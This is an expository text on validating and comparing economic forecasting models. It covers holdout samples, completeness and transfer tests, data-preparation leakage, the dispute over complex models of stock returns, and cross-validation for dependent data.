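Governments seldom run experiments of this kind. Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, propose imitating one by holding out the part of the data with the most unusual policy. Ordinary cross-validation usually draws its folds at random, so each contains much the same mix of policies. (Some forecasters of exports also depart from this, by leaving whole countries out of training.)

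Keane and Wolpin studied young American women's decisions about school, work, marriage, children and welfare. They fitted their models to data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and held out Texas, where welfare was least generous. A woman with one child and no earnings could receive an average of $377 a month in Texas, compared with $480 to $654 in the other five states.

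They compared a structural model, in which women plan ahead, with four versions of a multinomial logit. The logit gives the probability of each combination of choices based on a woman's characteristics, her past choices and the level of benefits, without modeling her plans. All five models fitted the training states about equally well. For Texas, however, one logit wrongly predicted that nearly all women would be on welfare, even though a significance test on the training data had favored including its extra benefit variables.

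A logit with a separate constant for each state had the lowest errors in Texas, and the structural model did slightly worse. The logit's low errors were partly due to leakage, because the constant for Texas requires data from Texas, and Keane and Wolpin estimated it from the test set.

Keane and Wolpin then used the models to predict what would happen if the other five states adopted Texas's lower benefits. The logit that had forecast Texas best predicted that many more women would go on welfare and many fewer would work. A logit without state constants got the directions right but not the sizes. It predicted that among white women in their late twenties, welfare participation would fall by 3.8 percentage points and employment would rise by 12.2. The structural model's predictions were more modest. Its largest effects were for Hispanic women in their early twenties, whose welfare participation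 would fall by 5 points and employment would rise by 3.

The state constants are a likely reason for the first logit's strange prediction. They absorb the lasting differences between states, so the logit estimates the effect of benefits only from year-to-year changes. Women may respond differently to a cut they expect to be temporary than to a permanent one, as the Lucas critique would suggest. Recessions may also put more women on welfare and lead states to cut benefits, which would make lower benefits appear to increase participation.

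On this evidence, Keane and Wolpin trust only the structural model for policy advice. But they had no data on what would happen if the five states cut benefits, so they judged the predictions by their prior beliefs. They were confident, for example, that lower benefits would reduce welfare participation, and that employment would not rise by more than participation fell. These beliefs are reasonable and give good grounds for distrusting the logits, but weaker grounds for trusting the structural model, because its assumptions largely guarantee predictions of this kind. A real test became possible after the sample ended, when the United States changed its welfare rules in the mid-1990s.

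Holding out the most unusual policy also has a drawback. In Mexico, the held-out families were the only ones who had received the subsidy, so they were the best source of information about its effect. In *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) point out that holding out data is suboptimal from a Bayesian perspective, because a Bayesian would use all the data and favor the models that had given those data the highest probability in advance. They do find a formal justification for holding data back when data mining prevents this ideal analysis. Inoue and Kilian described the same trade-off, but nothing in the training set here can replace the only families who received a subsidy, as it could if the data had been split into random halves with similar information.

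### How much a theory captures and how much it rules out

A contest between two theories does not show how much better a third could do. Choice-prediction competitions, for example, rank models by their forecasts of people's decisions, but even the winner may miss most of what is predictable. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a score for this in "Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models" (2022):

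*completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest achievable error)*

If a naive rule has an error of 100, the model 70 and the best possible rule 60, the model is 75 percent complete, meaning it captures three quarters of the improvement possible with the same inputs. In a laboratory, where many people value the same lottery, economists can estimate the lowest achievable error by predicting the average answer for each lottery. With most other data, they have to use a flexible machine-learning algorithm in place of the best possible rule. If that algorithm misses some of the pattern, the model looks more complete than it is.

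Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete for lotteries with two outcomes. But a well-known model of learning was only about 30 percent complete in a study of people who played the same game repeatedly. The researchers examined which inputs mattered most to a machine-learning algorithm and found that players sorted their possible moves into two classes and tended not to choose from the same class twice in a row. When the researchers added this pattern to the model, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

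High completeness is less impressive if the model could have fitted almost anything, so Fudenberg and other colleagues also measure restrictiveness. They generate many random patterns of behavior, fit the model to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

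Prospect theory allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. According to Liang, a popular version of the theory scores only 0.28 on a measure of how much it rules out for lotteries with two outcomes, so its good fit to such lotteries is weak evidence that it describes the right mechanism. The theory rules out more when the lotteries have more possible outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

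These scores are calculated with each theory's parameters free to vary. But economists who use prospect theory already have a fair idea of its parameter values. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew the parameters from ranges based on earlier studies instead of fitting them to the test data. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility theory, the classic model in which people maximize the average utility of the prizes, kept 85 percent. Disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3 percent, so nearly all its success came from fitting.

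The earlier studies also narrow the range of parameters so much that they exclude most of the behavior the formulas allow. Prospect theory with its usual parameters is therefore much more restrictive than its formula alone. In Einsiedler's comparison, it was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

### When the ranking changes with the setting

A theory of risky choice should also work for people and lotteries that were not used to fit it. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data on 44 groups of subjects from 14 experimental papers. They compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two flexible algorithms at predicting the sure payment that people considered equal in value to a lottery with two outcomes. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of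 many decision trees, and kernel regression, which bases its predictions mainly on similar lotteries in the training data.

In the first test, each method was trained and tested within the same group, using ten-fold cross-validation. Both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility theory.

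They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair of groups. The ranking reversed, mainly because of the worst cases. At the 95th percentile, the algorithms' errors were roughly twice those of the theories. The random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower.

Prospect theory is also very flexible for these lotteries, as its restrictiveness score shows, so the algorithms' flexibility to learn a particular group's quirks doesn't explain their difficulty well. Andrews and colleagues found a better explanation in a single study of subjects from 30 countries, almost all of whom had valued the same 27 lotteries. The algorithms transferred about as well as the theories there, so their difficulty was mostly with new lotteries rather than new people.

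Suppose, for example, that a lottery pays 10 dollars or nothing with equal probability, and people in the training data value it at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. Expected utility theory can fit the same value with a suitable degree of risk aversion. If another group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both predictions are 1 dollar too low. Now consider a lottery that pays 20 dollars with a probability of 10 percent and 10 dollars otherwise, which people value at 11 dollars. The theory predicts just under 11 dollars, but the tree still predicts 3, even though the smallest possible prize is 10.

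The variety of the training data matters for the same reason. In three of the 44 groups, the lotteries all had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. After training on one of these groups, the random forest's error was typically more than five times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times after training on any other group. The gap also shrank when Andrews and colleagues trained each method on three groups instead of one. The theories' lead might therefore disappear with enough varied data.

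When the two rankings differ, a forecaster should use the one that matches the task. An insurer that wants to predict how its customers will choose among familiar plans can train a flexible algorithm on their past choices. If it wants to predict demand for a new kind of plan, a theory is safer. Liang cites a similar result for cash payments like Mexico's, where structural models gave better policy recommendations for new settings than black-box methods.

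The ranking across settings is usually a more informative test of the theories themselves. The algorithms' small lead within groups suggests that prospect theory misses something, but what it misses may be peculiar to each group. Economists offer prospect theory as an account of risky choice in general, so a failure to transfer would be stronger evidence against it. Its success in transferring shows that it captures something that different lotteries have in common. But expected utility theory also transferred better than the algorithms, so this result does not show which of the two theories is right.

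Forecasters can also combine structural and data-driven models. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, a neural network first learns from artificial data generated by a structural model and then from real data. The network priced options substantially better than either the structural model or purely data-driven methods. This may be the best way to forecast, but its success is weak evidence for the theory, because the network can learn to correct the theory's mistakes.

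## How data preparation changes the result

Before fitting a model, economists usually choose a version of the published figures, remove trends and seasonal swings, rescale the variables, deal with outliers and gaps, and sometimes turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question. Any of these steps can determine which model wins, either by favoring one of the models or through leakage, which lets information about the test data reach a model before scoring.

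### Which version of the figures

In January 2009, US statisticians estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. They have since revised the fall to about 8.5 percent. If one model had forecast a fall of 4 percent and another a fall of 8 percent, the first would have been more accurate judged by the early figure and the second judged by the revised one.

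The data vintage also affects the forecasts themselves. The machine-learning model in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* beat professional forecasters five quarters ahead, but its use of 2020-vintage data may explain some of that lead.

Nelson Mark found in 1995 that economic models could forecast exchange rates better than a random walk at horizons of several years. In "Exchange Rate Forecasting: The Errors We've Really Made" (2003), Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright repeated such tests with dozens of vintages of the same OECD database. Mark's favorable result appeared only with vintages from a two-year window around the one he had used, and data revisions eventually removed about a third of the improvement over the random walk. But the models consistently forecast better with the figures as first released than with fully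 revised ones, probably because currency traders react to the figures available at the time.

Economists who estimate their models on old vintages of data still have to choose which figures to score the forecasts against. In *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, Ray Fair recommends the latest revised data over the first or second release. He also accepts revised data for estimation, because the vintage usually makes little difference to the results. One of the studies whose forecasts he uses found that the relative performance of its models did not depend on the vintage, and another got broadly the same results when it scored its forecasts against other versions of the outcomes.

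Fair's own comparison supports this. It covers four sets of DSGE forecasts, one from models estimated on revised data and three from models estimated on old vintages. In all four, the output forecasts contained information that past output did not, but forecasts of the price level based on past prices alone were better than the DSGE forecasts. The sets cover different periods, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data vintage.

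Fair's argument is stronger for scoring than for inputs, because an economist can give each model the data available at the time of the forecast and still score it on the latest figures. Three of the four sets allow this. Revised data have a drawback even for scoring, because they can include later changes in definition. In 2013 US statisticians began to count research and development as investment, which raised measured output by more than 2 percent. A 2005 forecast of the level of output would now look too low for that reason alone, although growth rates changed much less.

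### Trends and seasons

Smoothing a series can reveal its future. Suppose *y* is a random walk, so that nobody can predict its next change, and an economist smooths it with a centered three-term average:

*m(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t) + y(t+1)] / 3*

Rearranging this gives:

*y(t+1) = 3m(t) − y(t) − y(t−1)*

If the last two values are 5 and 6, and *m(t)*, the average of those two and the next value, is 5, then the next value must be 15 − 6 − 5 = 4. A regression that includes *m(t)* and the last two values will recover this formula and forecast even a random walk without error. Holding out a test set doesn't prevent this if the economist smooths the series before splitting it, because every *m(t)* in the test set is then calculated from the value being forecast.

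Economists often remove trends with the Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter, which chooses the trend τ that minimizes:

*Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]² + λ Σ {[τ(t+1) − τ(t)] − [τ(t) − τ(t−1)]}²*

The first sum measures how far the trend is from the data, and the second measures how much the trend's slope changes. A larger λ gives a smoother trend, and the usual value for quarterly data is 1,600. The difference between the series and its trend is the gap. If *y* is the logarithm of output, this is one estimate of the output gap, which forecasters use instead of unemployment in many versions of the Phillips curve.

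The ordinary filter is two-sided, meaning the trend in each quarter depends on later quarters as well as earlier ones. A random walk is often above this trend because its later values are lower, so a positive gap between the two wrongly appears to predict a fall. In a long quarterly random walk with λ = 1,600, the gap alone appears to explain about 13 percent of the variance of the next quarter's change and about 37 percent of the variance of the change over the next year, although the true figure is zero in both cases.

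A one-sided filter avoids this leakage. The economist runs the filter on the data up to quarter *t*, keeps only the last value of the trend, and repeats this for every quarter. The gap then cannot predict a random walk, but the estimate of the trend is rougher. The latest observation has a weight of about 20 percent in the trend for its own quarter, compared with less than 6 percent for an observation in the middle of a long sample, so a chance movement in the latest quarter shifts that quarter's trend much more than one in mid-sample would.

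In "The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time" (2002), Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden compared estimates of the US output gap based on the data available at the time with later estimates for the same quarters, using several methods of removing the trend. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mostly from the difficulty of estimating the trend at the end of the sample, and less from changes to the published output figures. An economist who uses old vintages of the data but estimates the trend by running a two-sided filter over the whole of the latest vintage therefore removes only the smaller part of the later information that leaks into the test.

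In a later study of inflation forecasts (2005), they found that many of the gaps calculated with hindsight seemed quite useful for predicting inflation. The gaps as estimated at the time did much worse, especially in comparison with a simple model based on past inflation and output growth. Someone who ran only the first contest would have concluded that the Phillips curve forecasts well. (Many models of banking crises use a similar gap, between credit and its trend.)

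Seasonal adjustment usually involves two-sided averages too. To judge how much of a rise in December sales is seasonal, statisticians compare it with other Decembers, including later ones. Figures for 2015 that they adjusted in 2026 therefore contain a little information about 2016 and after. An economist can avoid this by using adjusted figures from an old vintage or by using unadjusted data. With unadjusted data, each model needs its own way of handling the seasons, so the comparison partly tests how well each model does that.

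Averaging can make a target easier to forecast even without leakage. If *y* is a monthly random walk, the monthly change in its three-month trailing average is one third of the sum of the last three monthly changes in *y*. A forecaster working one month ahead already knows two of those three changes, which account for two thirds of the variance. If a model beats a "no change" forecast on such a target, its advantage may come only from the averaging.

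### Scaling and choosing variables

The units of a variable make no difference to the forecasts of an ordinary regression. They do matter in many machine-learning methods, including ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty *z* times the sum of the squared coefficients. With one variable and no intercept, the estimated slope is:

*slope = Σxy / (Σx² + z)*

Suppose *x* is an interest rate in percent, Σ*x*² is 100, Σ*xy* is 50 and the penalty *z* is 10. The slope is about 0.45, and the forecast for an interest rate of 2 percent is 0.91. If the economist writes 2 percent as 0.02 and keeps the same penalty, Σ*x*² falls to 0.01 and Σ*xy* to 0.5. The forecast for the same interest rate is now 0.001.

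In "Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter" (2021), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and co-authors found that giving machine-learning models moving averages of the predictors could improve forecasts considerably. They also compared forecasting average growth over several months directly with forecasting each month's growth and averaging the results. The two methods give the same forecast with ordinary regression, but the second could be substantially more accurate with machine-learning methods. The way an economist transforms the data may therefore change whether a regression or a neural network forecasts better, even when both models get the same data.

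To put variables on a common scale, economists usually subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Calculating these from the full sample causes leakage, because they then include information from the test period. Suppose inflation is about 8 percent throughout the training period and 2 percent throughout an equally long test period. The full-sample mean is about 5 percent, so a model in which inflation returns to its mean will correctly predict a fall. With the training data alone, the mean is about 8 percent and the same model predicts no change.

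Preparing the full dataset before cross-validation can bias the estimated error even when the preparation ignores the outcome variable, though many researchers believe this is safe. Amit Moscovich and Saharon Rosset tested three such steps in "On the Cross-Validation Bias Due to Unsupervised Preprocessing" (2022): rescaling variables, keeping only those with the highest variance, and merging rare categories. All three could bias the estimate substantially and lead researchers to choose a worse model. The bias can make a model look either better or worse than it is.

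Choosing variables by their correlation with the outcome is much more dangerous. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 observations in two equal classes and 5,000 variables that are random noise. The researcher keeps the 100 variables that correlate best with the class in the full dataset and then runs cross-validation. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, although any method's true error rate is 50 percent.

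Ranks can cause a similar problem. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) studies forecasts scored by whether they rank an observation higher than a simple baseline does when its outcome is also higher. If the same reference observations determine all the ranks, their peculiarities move the forecast's score and the outcome's in the same direction. In one experiment with 1,000 datasets and no real skill, a test wrongly found skill in 402 datasets when the references were shared and in 41 when they were separate.

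Researchers can prevent test data from influencing scaling and variable selection by using only the training data to calculate means and standard deviations and to choose variables, and by repeating these steps for every fold or forecast date.

### Outliers, gaps and thresholds

A single extreme observation can decide which model wins when forecasts are compared by squared error. Suppose model A misses by 1 point in 39 quarters and by 30 in the quarter when a pandemic starts, while model B misses by 1.5 points in the 39 quarters and by 20 in the other. Model B wins with a mean squared error of 12.2, against 23.5 for model A. Without the pandemic quarter, model A wins with 1 against 2.25. Both results are correct, but the second is of little use to someone choosing a model to use in a crisis.

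Removing outliers from the training data is easier to defend. In "How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020" (2022), Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that dropping the extreme pandemic months may be acceptable for estimating a model's coefficients but not for forecasting, because the model then greatly underestimates how uncertain the future is.

Filling gaps can cause the same leakage as smoothing. If a country reports 10 for year one and 14 for year three, a straight line between them gives 12 for year two. A model that has the figures for years one and two can then calculate the figure for year three as 2 × 12 − 10 = 14. Carrying the last known value forward avoids this. So does dropping incomplete observations, but if poor countries report less often, the test will then mostly compare the models on rich ones.

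Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no target discards information about the size of the errors. Suppose an economy grows by −0.1, 0.2 and 3 percent in three years. Model A forecasts 0.1, 0.3 and 3 percent, so it is never off by more than 0.2 percentage points, but it misses the year of falling output. Model B forecasts −3, 2 and 1 percent and gets the direction right every time. If the question is only whether output will fall, model B wins. The threshold can also leak information from the test period, for example when an economist defines a crisis as one of the worst 10 percent of years in the full sample. Forecasters of new exports must also set a threshold for how much of a product a country has to sell before it counts as an exporter.

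### The dispute over complex models of stock returns

Several of these choices are central to a current dispute in finance. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. At least six papers had challenged their findings by August 2025, according to Brown (2025) in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*.

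Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return on the US stock market from 15 variables. Fourteen come from a dataset by Goyal and Welch and include interest rates and dividend yields, and the last is the previous month's return. The researchers turn these into as many as 12,000 new variables, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15. Ridge regression then estimates a coefficient for each new variable from only the previous 12 months of data.

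With so many coefficients, countless combinations of them fit the 12 months exactly, and with a penalty close to zero the method selects the combination with the smallest coefficients. Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* why this can work. Forecasts are worst when there are about as many variables as observations, because only one combination then fits exactly and its coefficients are erratic. With more variables, more combinations fit exactly, including some with smaller coefficients, which make the forecasts steadier.

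An investor who held more stocks when the forecast was higher would have earned an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. The Sharpe ratio is the average return in excess of a safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return. The part of the return that did not come from holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9, well above the usual threshold of about 2. Kelly advises using as many variables as the computer can handle.

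Forecasts can improve as a model becomes more complex even if its variables have no predictive power. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw on a theoretical result for a simplified case with many unrelated variables, none of which has an effect. If there are γ variables per observation and γ is greater than 1, the estimated coefficients add σ²/(γ − 1) to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With γ = 2 this addition equals the noise variance, and with γ = 1,000 it is about 0.1 percent of it. The forecasts improve because the useless coefficients shrink toward zero, but a constant forecast would still be better.

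Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains where the profits came from. With more variables than observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 monthly returns in the training window, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble the current ones. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the latest months get the most weight. All the weights are smaller when the predictors are volatile. The resulting strategy follows momentum, buying after prices have risen, and holds less in turbulent times.

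Nagel built a simple strategy from the past 12 months of data. Its weights fall evenly from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and are then divided by the variance of the predictors. The strategy had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the complex model on the same unscaled returns. When Nagel controlled for the simple strategy's returns, the complex model's t-statistic fell to 0.9.

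The complex model might still have learned from the data that momentum pays. To test that, Nagel altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The complex model still bought after rises and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but kept their persistence and their changes in volatility. The complex model did almost as well as it had with the original variables.

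Scaling the returns explains only a small part of the original result. Kelly and colleagues divide each return by the market's volatility over the previous 12 months. If the expected return is always 0.5 percent a month, the scaled expected return is 0.125 when volatility is 4 percent and 0.0625 when it is 8 percent. The scaled return is therefore partly predictable even though the unscaled return is not. Nagel found that this scaling raised the complex model's t-statistic from 2.4 to 2.8.

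The missing intercept matters more. Kelly and colleagues include no intercept and do not center the data (subtract the means). They defend this on the grounds that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use scaled returns, which average 0.16. Many of the random variables hardly change over 12 months, so they can take the place of the missing intercept and bring the average return back into the forecast. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing one choice at a time, with 12,000 variables and the penalty that had given the best results in the original study:

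| Strategy, 1931–2020 | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with the 12-month-average strategy | t-statistic after accounting for the market and that strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.51 | – | – |
| Average return of the past 12 months as the forecast | 0.43 | 1 | – |
| Complex model, original form | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| Complex model, centered variables but no intercept | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
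| Complex model with an intercept | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

If the variables are centered without adding an intercept, the model cannot include the average return and loses most of its performance. Adding an intercept restores the performance, but the strategy is then almost the same as betting on the average return of the past 12 months. That average explains the original form less completely, with a correlation of 0.50. Over the whole period, none of these strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the market.

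The table also relies on hindsight, because it uses the penalty that worked best over the full sample. When Guo and colleagues instead chose the penalty each month from the training data, the Sharpe ratio of the original form fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

Daniel Buncic objected to the missing intercept and to how Kelly and colleagues average their results. Because the 12,000 variables are random, Kelly and colleagues repeat the exercise with many draws, calculate the performance of each, and average it. Buncic averages the forecasts first and then calculates the performance. With this change and an intercept, the advantage of complex models disappears. According to Nagel, Kelly and colleagues reply that averaging the forecasts of many small models effectively produces one complex model. This is a reasonable defense against Buncic's second point, but it does not explain why they left out the intercept.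 *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a Korean seminar presentation, reports that they left it out because it would let the model learn the well-known momentum effect. If Nagel is right, the model produces a momentum strategy anyway.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They also object that Nagel's simple strategy is an unfair benchmark because he designed it after seeing what the complex model did. This objection has some force but does not apply to the 12-month average or to Nagel's test with altered returns. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) argues that the critiques need not overturn the main evidence for complexity, but that results can depend on the design and the estimator.

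For the US market with 12 months of training data, the critics have the better evidence. A model that had learned to predict returns would not have kept buying after rises when the data showed that falls followed. This does not refute the mathematical argument for complexity, which concerns returns that are to some extent predictable. Kelly also reports the same pattern for foreign stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, and reports that complex models do better in comparisons of thousands of individual stocks. Nagel finds a similar momentum effect in individual stocks, but accepts that a short training period may contain more usable information there, because each month provides many returns instead of one.

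## Splitting the data when observations depend on each other

Even when an economist prepares every fold correctly, the split itself can leak information about the test data into the training set. Unemployment this month is close to unemployment last month, neighboring countries often have recessions together, and a banking crisis can last for years. If closely related observations are divided between the training and test sets, the test is too easy.

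### Random folds and a rule based on the date

In *k*-fold cross-validation, the economist shuffles the observations and divides them into *k* folds of equal size, where *k* is often ten. The economist fits the model to all the folds except the first, then predicts the observations in the first. After doing the same for each of the other folds, the economist averages the prediction errors across all observations. This uses scarce data efficiently, because every observation serves for both training and testing. If the observations are independent draws from the same population, the average is a good estimate of the error on new data, because a held-out observation resembles the training data no more than a new one would.

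Suppose that a country either fixes its exchange rate or lets it float, and that each year it keeps the previous year's policy with a probability of 90 percent. An economist has 100 years of data, and the only predictor is the date. A nearest-neighbor rule predicts that each year's policy is the same as in the closest year in the training set. If the closest year is *d* years away, the chance that this is right is:

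*½ + ½ × 0.8^d*

The rule's expected accuracy is 90 percent when the closest training year is one year away, 66 percent at five years and 51 percent at twenty. With ten random folds, at least one of the two adjacent years is in the training set about 99 percent of the time, so the rule scores almost 90 percent. If the economist instead trains it on years 1 to 60 and tests it on years 81 to 100, the closest training year is always year 60, and the expected score is about 50 percent, no better than chance.

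The score of 90 percent is correct for filling in a missing year when the years on either side are known, but a forecaster never knows the following year. The rule also does not explain why countries change their exchange-rate policy.

Few economists would use the date as their only predictor, but a flexible algorithm can infer the approximate date from any variable with a steady trend, such as population. Random folds can therefore make the algorithm look better than a simple regression even if it has found nothing useful for forecasting.

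### Separating the test data from the training data

The usual remedies keep related observations out of the training set. The table shows how several of them would split 120 months of data for a single test.

| Design | Test set | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 12 months scattered over the sample | The other 108 months |
| Ten blocked folds | 61–72 | 1–60 and 73–120 |
| h-block, *h* = 6 | 61 | 1–54 and 68–120 |
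| hv-block, *h* = 6, *v* = 5 | 61–71 | 1–54 and 78–120 |
| Recursive evaluation | 61 | 1–60 |
| Recursive evaluation with a gap of six months | 61 | 1–54 |

Blocked folds are consecutive stretches of time, so only the observations near the edges of a block have close neighbors in the training set. In the exchange-rate example, ten blocks of ten years would lower the expected score of the date rule from 90 to about 75 percent. Also removing the ten years on either side of each block from the training set would lower it to between 52 and 53 percent, but would leave as few as 70 of the 90 training years.

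The h-block design tests one observation at a time and leaves *h* observations on each side out of the training data. The hv-block design tests a stretch of 2*v* + 1 observations with the same gaps, then moves along by one observation and repeats. Jeff Racine proposed hv-block in 2000 because h-block tends to choose models with too many variables, even with plenty of data. He meant the longer test sets to correct this, but his argument requires them to become much larger than the training sets as the data grow, which would leave a researcher with 200 quarters of data few quarters for estimating each model.

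Racine's simulations supported the method, but the theory is incomplete. Zheng (2019) showed in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* that Racine had relied on a proof for designs that test every pair of observations together equally often. The hv-block design does not do this, so it remained an open question whether the method reliably finds the right model in large samples.

All these block designs train the model on data from after the test period as well as before it. That is reasonable if the economy works the same way throughout, but it could hide the fact that a model forecasts poorly when the economy changes. Recursive evaluation avoids this by training only on past data. But it never tests the early years, and its first forecasts come from models fitted to little data.

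Even recursive evaluation needs a gap between the last training observation and the forecast date if the outcome covers several periods. Suppose an economist in December 2010 forecasts inflation over the next 12 months. The training observation for June 2010 pairs that month's predictors with inflation up to June 2011, which was not yet known. The last usable observation is the one for December 2009. An economist who trains on observations up to November 2010 includes an outcome that shares 11 of its 12 months with the one to be forecast. Even if monthly inflation rates were independent, the correlation between those two outcomes would be 11/12, or about 0.92. The gap prevents this leakage but excludes the most recent observations, which may be the most relevant.

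With data on many countries, economists can keep whole groups of observations in the same fold. If a crisis lasts four years, random folds may put three of them in the training set and one in the test set, so all four should stay together. Holding out whole countries, as some forecasters of new exports do, shows whether a model works in a new country. But the training set still contains 2008 for all the other countries, and a flexible model could use the oil price to identify 2008 as a year of crises. Holding out whole years prevents that, but leaves each country's other years in the training set. A forecaster predicting future crises also needs to train on earlier years and test on later ones, an issue in the dispute over predicting banking crises. Grouping leaves fewer independent tests, because a dataset of 1,000 country-years may contain only 20 countries.

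Engineers face the same problem when they cut one recording into many overlapping windows. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a study of wind-speed forecasts in which accuracy differed by 20.5 percent between appropriate and inappropriate forms of cross-validation. It also cites a study of ships' fuel consumption in which random splitting could change the ranking of the models.

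Cross-validation also tends to overstate a model's accuracy when researchers use the same folds to choose its settings and to measure that accuracy. Suppose they try 20 useless and unrelated versions of a model on 100 independent yes-or-no outcomes, where guessing is right half the time. The best version will score about 59 percent on average. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem. The researchers set aside one outer fold, choose the settings by cross-validation within the remaining data, refit the model on those data, and then score it on the outer fold. The main drawback is computing time, because five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 versions require 500 fits before the final refits. If the data are dependent, both rounds of cross-validation need the precautions described above.

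### When ordinary folds are good enough

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that economists can use ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation, with random folds, for purely autoregressive models as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a series only from its own past values, so they already account for the dependence between observations when this condition holds.

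In the exchange-rate example, a rule that predicts "the same policy as last year" scores about 90 percent both on random folds and when it forecasts one year ahead. The date rule fails the condition because its errors are strongly correlated from one year to the next. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a package for the statistical program Stata, concludes that ordinary folds are suitable for an autoregression with too many lags (past values), since its errors will be uncorrelated if nothing else is badly wrong with it. An autoregression with too few lags may have correlated errors, so ordinary folds may not be suitable for it.

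Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that uncorrelated errors are not quite enough. With squared errors, the expected result of cross-validation has three parts:

*noise + squared distance between prediction and true mean − 2 × covariance of prediction and held-out error*

An economist wants to choose the model with the smallest second part. The third part is zero with independent data, because the held-out error has no influence on the fitted coefficients, but in an autoregression it does. If a shock raises inflation in March and the economist holds out March, March inflation is still in the training set as the predictor for April. The resulting bias can differ between models, so it can change which one the economist chooses.

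Lusompa shows that the bias is generally not zero and notes that it disappears as the sample grows, but does not estimate its size. Simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues suggest that the bias is often tolerable. With artificial series of only 200 observations, ordinary cross-validation estimated a model's error more accurately than a single test period at the end of the sample, as long as the model was correctly specified.

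In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series. They applied each method to the first 70 percent of a series, then checked its estimate against the model's actual error on the last 30 percent. Ordinary cross-validation with random folds gave the best estimates on average for the 31 stationary series, meaning those whose average, variance and autocorrelations stayed the same over time, but it was among the worst methods for the other 31.

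Holding out later data, either once or repeatedly, worked best for the non-stationary series. For the repeated version, Cerqueira and colleagues chose ten random dates. For each date, they trained the model on a stretch of earlier data covering 60 percent of the sample and tested it on the next 10 percent. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the model's error, while methods that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it. The journal version, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic, 2020), reaches similar conclusions with 174 real series but recommends blocked rather than random folds for stationary ones.

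These results may not fully apply to economics. The series in the 2019 study were half-hourly, hourly or daily, most had thousands of observations, and the task was always to predict the next value. Economists often forecast a year ahead with a few hundred observations.

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) ran 46 models on monthly US data to forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. They forecast 1 to 24 months ahead, with 456 test months from 1980 to 2017 at each horizon. They scored every model by recursive evaluation with an expanding window, but used different methods to choose the models' settings within the training data. These methods were ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation, a smaller recursive evaluation at the end of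 the training set, and AIC and BIC, two formulas that reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters.

On average, *k*-fold cross-validation and BIC led to the most accurate forecasts. The small recursive evaluation keeps the data in time order, but it tests each setting on only the last part of the training data, so the choice of setting is noisier.

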